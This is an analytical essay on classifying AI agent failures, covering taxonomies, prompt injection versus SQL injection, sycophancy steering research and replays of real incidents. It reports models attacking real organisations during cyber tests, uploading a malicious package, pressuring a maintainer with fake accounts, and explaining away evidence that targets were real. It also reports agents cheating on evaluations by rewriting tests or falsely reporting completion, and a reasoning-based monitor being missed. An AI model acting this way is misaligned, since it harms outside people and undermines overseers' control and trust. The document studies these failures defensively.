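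The researchers also classified the remaining cases by the cause of the failure, the point in the task where it occurred, and the scenario. In most settings, more than half of the cases were new by this standard. But a case counted as new even if only its scenario was new, so some of these may be familiar failures in a different scenario. The study gives good reason to doubt that passing a benchmark shows an agent is safe, but it does not measure how many kinds of failure the benchmark lacks.

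As SafeAudit generated more cases, the uncovered share rose and then levelled off. Like the saturation that Cemri and colleagues reported, this plateau does not prove that nothing is missing, since SafeAudit may have reached the limit of what it can generate.

### Which entries go out of date

A list that was complete when it was written can also develop gaps later. Microsoft revised its taxonomy partly in response to new technology. The original had no dedicated coverage of agents that operate a computer through the screen, which have since moved from research into products. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) became the usual way to connect tools, and researchers recorded 99 vulnerabilities in related software in 2025. Microsoft's old entry for compromised tools still applied, but it was too general to help a developer decide what to check in an MCP server.

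Better models could make some entries in a failure taxonomy unnecessary. Cemri and colleagues accept that some failures in MAST come from the limits of current models, but argue that many reflect the design of the system around the model. If they are right, better models alone will not make the taxonomy obsolete.

The counterargument is that designs often compensate for a model's weaknesses. Suppose the email assistant's developer added a component that summarises long conversations because an older model lost track of them. With a newer model, the component may only add cost and discard useful details. Advice in a catalogue to include it would then be bad. Cemri and colleagues note that Anthropic has urged developers to avoid overly complex frameworks. Following that advice means removing such components as well as being slow to add them.

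Newer data support both views. In the traces that Sebin and colleagues labelled, Gemini 3 Flash never lost its conversation history, so the MAST entry for that failure may already be irrelevant for some agents. Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) found in *Ask Your Advisor* that another entry had become much more important.

The researchers paired Gemini 3 Flash, which did the work, with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave advice. A separate controller, ARIA, learned when to request it. The table shows the results on 50 software repair tasks, each repeated three times. Here an AI judge gave each failed run one main MAST label, and the researchers checked a sample of these against human labels.

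| System | Tasks solved | Cost | Failures mainly due to poor checking | Failures mainly due to ignored input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash alone | 18% | $11.48 | 86% | Not reported |
| Flash, deciding for itself when to ask | 29.3% | $15.77 | 83% | 0% |
| Flash, with ARIA deciding when to ask | 48% | $22.09 | 34% | 58% |
| Pro alone | 62% | $45.90 | Not reported | Not reported |

"Ignored other agent's input" was the rarest mode in MAST's first set of traces, at 0.2% of labels. With ARIA, it became the main cause of most of the remaining failures. Human reviewers confirmed that the weaker model had received relevant advice and not acted on it. When the system itself decided when to request advice, it did so less than once every two tasks, so it received little advice that it could ignore.

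Sowietzki and colleagues put the mode at 17.3% across all their experiments, compared with 1.9% in MAST's full dataset. The gap is too large to dismiss, but the two figures come from different kinds of system, and the labels may have been counted differently. On customer service tasks, under 7% of ARIA's consultations ended in ignored advice. Sowietzki and colleagues conclude that a failure profile is a property of the whole system rather than of the models in it, which supports Cemri and colleagues. Yet the stronger model alone solved more tasks than any arrangement of the two, at about twice ARIA's cost, so a better model was still the most effective remedy for a team that could afford it.

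Entries about a model's weaknesses, such as losing track of a conversation, are therefore likely to become outdated soonest as models improve. Entries tied to a product or protocol will stay relevant as long as people use it. An entry about how parts of a system interact may go unused for years and then become relevant again when developers adopt a new design. For example, a team that deleted MAST's rarest mode in 2025 would have had no label for the most common failure in Sowietzki and colleagues' repair system.

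Keeping every entry also makes testing more work. Microsoft's announcement describes seven additions and no removals, even though some predictions had failed. OWASP limits its list to ten entries, so any new risk has to replace an existing entry or share one.

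## Whether one name stands for one mechanism

A catalogue can have an entry for every failure that occurs and still put unrelated failures under one name. Suppose that, in the 20 traces that two raters both marked as leaks of a confidential file, planted instructions caused 12 of the leaks and faulty searches caused the other eight. The developer stops the planning model from reading strangers' mail, sees leaks fall from 20 a month to eight, and concludes that the change prevents 60% of leaks. Then attackers stop planting instructions, while a new way of naming files makes faulty searches more common. Soon there are 20 leaks a month again, all caused by faulty searches, which the change does not prevent.

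A simple test would have exposed the problem. Two failures share a mechanism if the same intervention changes both, provided that it alters only one suspected cause. Removing the send tool would stop all 20 leaks whether or not they had the same cause. Deleting the planted lines and replaying each run several times would show that only 12 of the leaks depended on those lines.

One such result can still mislead, because the other eight leaks might be harder cases of the same problem. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) uses a stricter standard from cognitive science, double dissociation, which requires showing that each of two processes can change while the other stays intact. For the email assistant, correcting the search results would have to stop the eight leaks without affecting the 12.

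### Complacency and situation awareness

Aviation researchers have argued over a similar problem. When a crew fails to notice that the autopilot has changed mode, investigators may blame complacency or a loss of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what will happen next. In *Human Factors and Folk Models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argue that such terms relabel the problem instead of explaining it. They object that complacency, their main example, doesn't break the problem into measurable parts, that no evidence could prove it wrong, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover.

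Complacency easily becomes a circular explanation for a missed mode change, because the miss is also the evidence that the crew was complacent. The label also leads to no remedy beyond telling pilots to pay more attention. The real cause might be an indicator that is hard to read, a second task that took up the crew's time, or training that never covered that mode. A clearer indicator would help only with the first of these.

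In reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) cite many experiments on all three concepts in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*, and argue that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and self-reports, separately from task performance. To measure situation awareness, for example, an experimenter can freeze a flight simulator, blank the displays and ask the pilot where the nearest aircraft is. The pilot's answer may be wrong even when the flying is perfect, or right just after a mistake. A claim that poor situation awareness caused a particular mistake can therefore be shown to be false, which answers the charge of circularity.

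The reply works well for experiments, where someone takes the measurement. It works less well for accident reports, because nobody took the measurement during the flight and the investigator has to infer the crew's state of mind from the outcome. Someone who labels an agent's trace is usually in the investigator's position. But a developer can replay an agent's run with one thing changed, which is not possible with an air crew.

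### Levels of abstraction in the Common Weakness Enumeration

MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard list of underlying flaws in software and hardware, grades its entries by how abstract they are. The examples below all belong to one branch.

| Level | What an entry describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | A theme that groups many weaknesses | Improper Neutralization |
| Class | A weakness in very general terms, usually independent of any language or technology | CWE-20, Improper Input Validation |
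| Base | A weakness with enough detail to suggest specific ways to detect and prevent it | Improper Use of Validation Framework |
| Variant | A weakness tied to a particular product, language or technology | ASP.NET Misconfiguration: Not Using Input Validation Framework |

MITRE discourages people from assigning real vulnerabilities to CWE-20, "Improper Input Validation". It explains that people often use the entry for reports with little information when a more specific one would fit, and that it isn't useful for analysing trends. An online shop that accepts an order for minus three chairs and a program that crashes on a malformed date both have improper input validation, but fixing one flaw does not fix the other. If CWE-20 reports doubled in a year, nobody could tell from the count which mistakes had become more common.

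A base-level entry must be specific enough to suggest a method of prevention, which is close to the intervention test. The agent lists have no such levels. OWASP's Memory and Context Poisoning would probably count as a class, because it covers steps with different remedies.

CWE-20 also attracts reports of attacks that input validation can't properly prevent. A website might ban apostrophes in its name field to keep out database commands, but then nobody called O'Brien could register. The proper fix is to send the name to the database separately from the command, and prompt injection has no equivalent.

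### Prompt injection and SQL injection

Websites send commands to their databases in a language called SQL. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and make the database run it. This is called SQL injection. Parameterised queries prevent it by sending the command with an empty slot and supplying the visitor's text separately. The database then treats the text as a value, even if it contains SQL or an apostrophe, as in the name O'Brien.

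Prompt injection, which got its name in 2022, resembles SQL injection. In both attacks, someone supplies data that a system carries out as an instruction. But David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, calls the comparison dangerous. Many security professionals he had spoken to assumed that the two were similar, which would lead them to expect a similar fix.

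A database handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can keep them separate. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, with no separate channel for data. Developers can mark untrusted text or train the model to prioritise its instructions, but David C describes these measures as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. The measures reduce the number of successful attacks, but he thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever eliminate the attacks the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

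David C would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a component that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own privileges for them. This name suggests a different intervention, limiting the model's privileges. He recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The email assistant could then open only what a supplier is allowed to see while it reads that supplier's message.

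The comparison with SQL injection is still somewhat useful for the program around the model. In the Dual LLM pattern, the planning model handles named variables without reading their contents, much like a parameterised query. But a planted line can still corrupt what the other model writes, so the same kind of fix only partly works for prompt injection.

### Goal hijacking and agent compromise

In June 2026, Microsoft added goal hijacking to its taxonomy because the first version had not clearly separated how an attacker compromises an agent from the objective of redirecting its goal. An attacker who takes over the email assistant could replace its standing instructions, while one who hijacks its goal could leave the assistant intact and write a message that looks like part of the job, such as a request from an "auditor" for copies of recent contracts. Reinstalling the assistant from a clean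 copy would end the takeover but would not stop the hijacking, because the clean copy would read the same message.

The split therefore passes the test, but the new entry still names an objective. An attacker can redirect an agent's goal through an email, a poisoned memory, an image on a screen or material planted early in a session. Each route has its own entry in Microsoft's taxonomy and calls for a different defence. A filter that checks one message at a time might catch the auditor's email. But Microsoft found that in session contamination, neither the planted material nor any later step looks clearly abnormal alone, so a defender has to analyse the whole session.

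Some interventions work on every route. For example, the developer could compare each action with the worker's original request and block those that don't serve it. The category "goal hijacking" is much more useful for building that check than for deciding which route to close first. MITRE ATLAS avoids the confusion by recording the attacker's goal as a tactic and the method as a technique.

### Sycophancy

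Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user excessively. An assistant might accept a wrong delivery date because the user insists on it, or praise the user's dull email as brilliant. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues intervened inside the model to test whether these behaviours have the same source.

As a model processes text, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for responses that showed a behaviour and subtracted the average for responses that did not. The result, w, is a direction associated with that behaviour. While the model was running, they added a multiple of this direction to its activations h:

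h′ = h + αw

A positive α should strengthen the behaviour and a negative one should weaken it. If agreement and praise came from the same mechanism, pushing along the direction for one should change both.

The researchers examined three behaviours: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. The claims were mostly simple, such as "18 − 12 = 5", and they used only questions the model answered correctly when nobody had suggested an answer. In Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, strengthening or suppressing one behaviour left the other two almost unchanged. Two smaller models gave similar results.

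The separation between true and false agreement is the most surprising, because the model repeats what the user said in both cases. In the early layers, the two directions were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that behaviors with the same label do not necessarily share a mechanism. Training an assistant to stop flattering people may therefore leave it as likely to accept false claims as before.

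Whether a split is right can also depend on the model. Baez and colleagues compared factual sycophancy, in which a model corrects a false claim and then gives in, with opinion sycophancy, in which it starts neutral and then adopts the user's view. They trained simple detectors on the activations for each kind and tested each detector on both kinds. In the detector scores below, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

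| Measure | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual detector on factual cases | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual detector on opinion cases | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion detector on opinion cases | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion detector on factual cases | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Similarity of the two directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |

Factual and opinion sycophancy look like one mechanism in Gemma and more like two in Llama. The separation in Llama was incomplete, because the direction for factual sycophancy could still shift the rate of opinion sycophancy by 19 percentage points, compared with 59 for the direction for opinion sycophancy. Sharing a mechanism is therefore a matter of degree, and no single catalogue entry could be right for every model. The study covers only two fairly small models, and Baez and colleagues acknowledge that subtle differences between their sets of conversations may have affected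 the results.

The answer also depends on where someone can intervene. Baez and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that training on human feedback can amplify sycophancy. If this training is the source, a company that changed it might reduce every form of sycophancy at once, even in a model that represents the forms separately. A developer who can only adjust the finished model would still have to treat them as separate problems.

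Some of what researchers count as sycophancy may not be a failure. *BASIL* (2025) points out that many tests count how often a model changes its answer after the user disagrees. But the user's reply may contain real evidence, in which case changing the answer can be reasonable.

### Agents that attacked real systems

Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Each model was asked to break into a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of information. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

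At first, Anthropic thought these were closer to operational failures than failures of the models, which seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew that diagnosis, writing that it should not have made strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said they believed. By then it had edited the recorded runs at important points and restarted the models from there to see whether they still attacked.

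The three incidents were quite different. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to its fictional target's. An internal research model broke into neighbouring systems after its assigned target shut down.

| Change to the recorded run | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
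|---|---|---|---|
| More signs that the target was real | No significant change in actions | Not reported | Engaged the target in 67% of replays, against 69% before |
| Direct statement that it was real | Never uploaded by the original route; 22% looked for a simulated one | Stopped in every replay | Not reported |
| Sign or instruction limiting access | Stopped at once in 90% of replays | Not reported | 23% after a warning banner; 0% after a note from the operator |
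| A way to abandon the task | Not reported | Gave up every time, within four turns of losing its target | Not reported |

"My target is part of the exercise" could describe the stated reasoning in all three cases, but the models responded to different corrections. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real. It inferred that it had permission to attack because the names matched and it could reach the company from the test network. Its behavior therefore didn't change when it saw proof that the company was real, but changed a lot when it saw a sign that access was forbidden.

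Evidence that the target was real affected Mythos 5's statements much more than its actions. At the point where it was about to commit to the PyPI plan, adding such evidence raised the share of replays in which it stated that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went on to act outside the test environment in about 45% of replays with or without the added evidence. A team that accepted the July diagnosis and made its targets look more real would have achieved little with either of these models.

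The internal research model did respond to whether a target was real. In the original run, it stopped after recognising a real company's name. It stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point, and in none when Anthropic replaced the name with a fictional one. Having a way to abandon the task also mattered. When Anthropic showed the model only unambiguous evidence that the systems were real, it left them alone but was still under pressure to finish a task it could no longer complete, and it started looking for other targets that might be simulated.

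Anthropic did not try every change on every model, and the changes differed in strength, so the comparison is not a clean double dissociation. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic found the same fading effect in the other two incidents, so repeating the limits throughout a long task might help with all three.

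The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated another attack by Mythos 5, this one during AISI's own tests, for which AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

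In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this run with simulated tools. The task was so long that the model periodically continued from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers edited the summary the model was using just before it submitted the code, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the model was on the real internet. They let some copies of the model continue for up to 50 turns and asked others directly about the situation.

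After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples.

These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's, in which one direct statement stopped the original plan. The position of the statement may explain the difference. Anthropic put it in the tool output immediately before the model's next action, at an early stage of the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues put theirs in a long summary when the model was about to submit the code, and in one sample the model weighed contradictory statements in that summary. The fading scope reminders also suggest that position matters. Replaying one incident with the same sentence in both places would test this directly.

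Together, the replays help to separate several explanations for Mythos 5's behaviour:

- If the model had simply made an honest mistake about the target, good evidence should have corrected it. In both investigations, evidence often changed its answers without changing its actions.
- If harm to real people made no difference to it, Anthropic's direct statement should have had no effect. It stopped the original plan every time.
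- If its reasoning leaned towards whatever conclusion let the task continue, it should explain away ambiguous evidence and stop when none of the evidence is ambiguous. This fits both sets of results best.

Two other findings support the last explanation, which both organisations favour. Mythos 5 classified 79% of its tool outputs as signs of a real system when shown them one at a time and out of context, but had clearly described about 1% that way during the run. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the model's clearly invalid reasons for its view of the maintainer always favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

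The replays do not explain why the model was more careful when answering questions than when acting. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not test this without information about the training. The size of the gap also depended on the question. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, the models said an attack would harm real people. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three of them.

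Good behaviour can also have more than one mechanism. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, while Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs. GPT-5.5's stated reasons for holding back were mainly practical obstacles, so it might attack if the attack were easier. Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. But newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they act as intended. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the improvement would last outside tests. Crediting new training with stopping the attacks may repeat the email developer's mistake.

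### Cheating

In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of models' cyber capabilities. Evaluators therefore have good reason to distrust an unchecked score. But "cheating" can cover several behaviours, and a developer has to know which of them occurred to repair an agent.

NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for cases in which an agent solves a test using information it was not meant to have and would not have in the real setting. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug might find the official fix online. An agent may also game the scorer, for example by rewriting the program's tests so that broken code passes. It may do the task properly but use forbidden access, or do only part of the task and report that it has finished. These behaviours can occur together. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 25 of the incidents involve both overreach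 and deception, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face combined several of these behaviours.

Suppose two agents each cheat in 8% of runs, one always by looking up answers and the other always by rewriting tests. Cutting off the internet would bring the first agent's rate to zero and leave the second's at 8%. Which agent appears to cheat more would also depend on the choice of scenarios. If 20 scenarios had answers online and only five had editable tests, the agent that looks up answers would have many more chances to cheat.

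Even a single behaviour can have different causes. An agent may look up an answer because nobody told it not to, or because the task is impossible and it has no way to give up. Evaluators could separate these causes by stating the rule in some runs and allowing the agent to abandon the task in others. If lookups fell in only one group, that would suggest which remedy to use. Counts of a behaviour also depend on what evaluators detect. NIST had people check each case of successful cheating that it reported, but warns that its figures reflect what its analysis tool detected and are not an absolute claim about how any model behaves.

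### What broad names are good for

When an email assistant leaks a contract, the company should switch off the send tool, warn the people affected and save the trace. It can do all of this without knowing the mechanism, and waiting for a diagnosis could allow more leaks. A broad name such as "data leak" also lets a worker report the problem without guessing at its cause.

Broad names can also suit detection. Baez and colleagues trained a combined detector on factual and opinion sycophancy, and in Llama it scored 0.92 on each, at least as well as the specialised detectors. For reducing sycophancy in the same model, separate directions worked better than a combined one, lowering the factual rate to 9% rather than 11% and the opinion rate to 7% rather than 14%.

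Anthropic's new live monitors, which block dangerous behaviour as it happens, also reliably caught what the models had done in these incidents, even though the causes differed. But a monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 attack because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. A detector for a broad category is safer if it relies on an agent's actions rather than its explanation, which may be part of the failure.

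Splitting a category also has drawbacks. Raters tend to agree less on finer labels, and each label has fewer cases. If the developer divided the 20 leaks among five causes, each group would have about four, too few to show whether a repair had worked. Each proposed cause also needs its own replays, which require time and a faithful copy of the tools. A split can also be unnecessary. In Gemma, for example, factual and opinion sycophancy might not need separate treatments.

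A developer can avoid most of these problems by recording the broad name immediately and adding the mechanism only after testing it. All 20 leaks would keep the same broad label. The 12 that stop when the developer deletes the planted lines would get a second label, and the eight that stop when the developer corrects the search results would get a different one. The mechanism field would stay blank until a replay had explained the leak.
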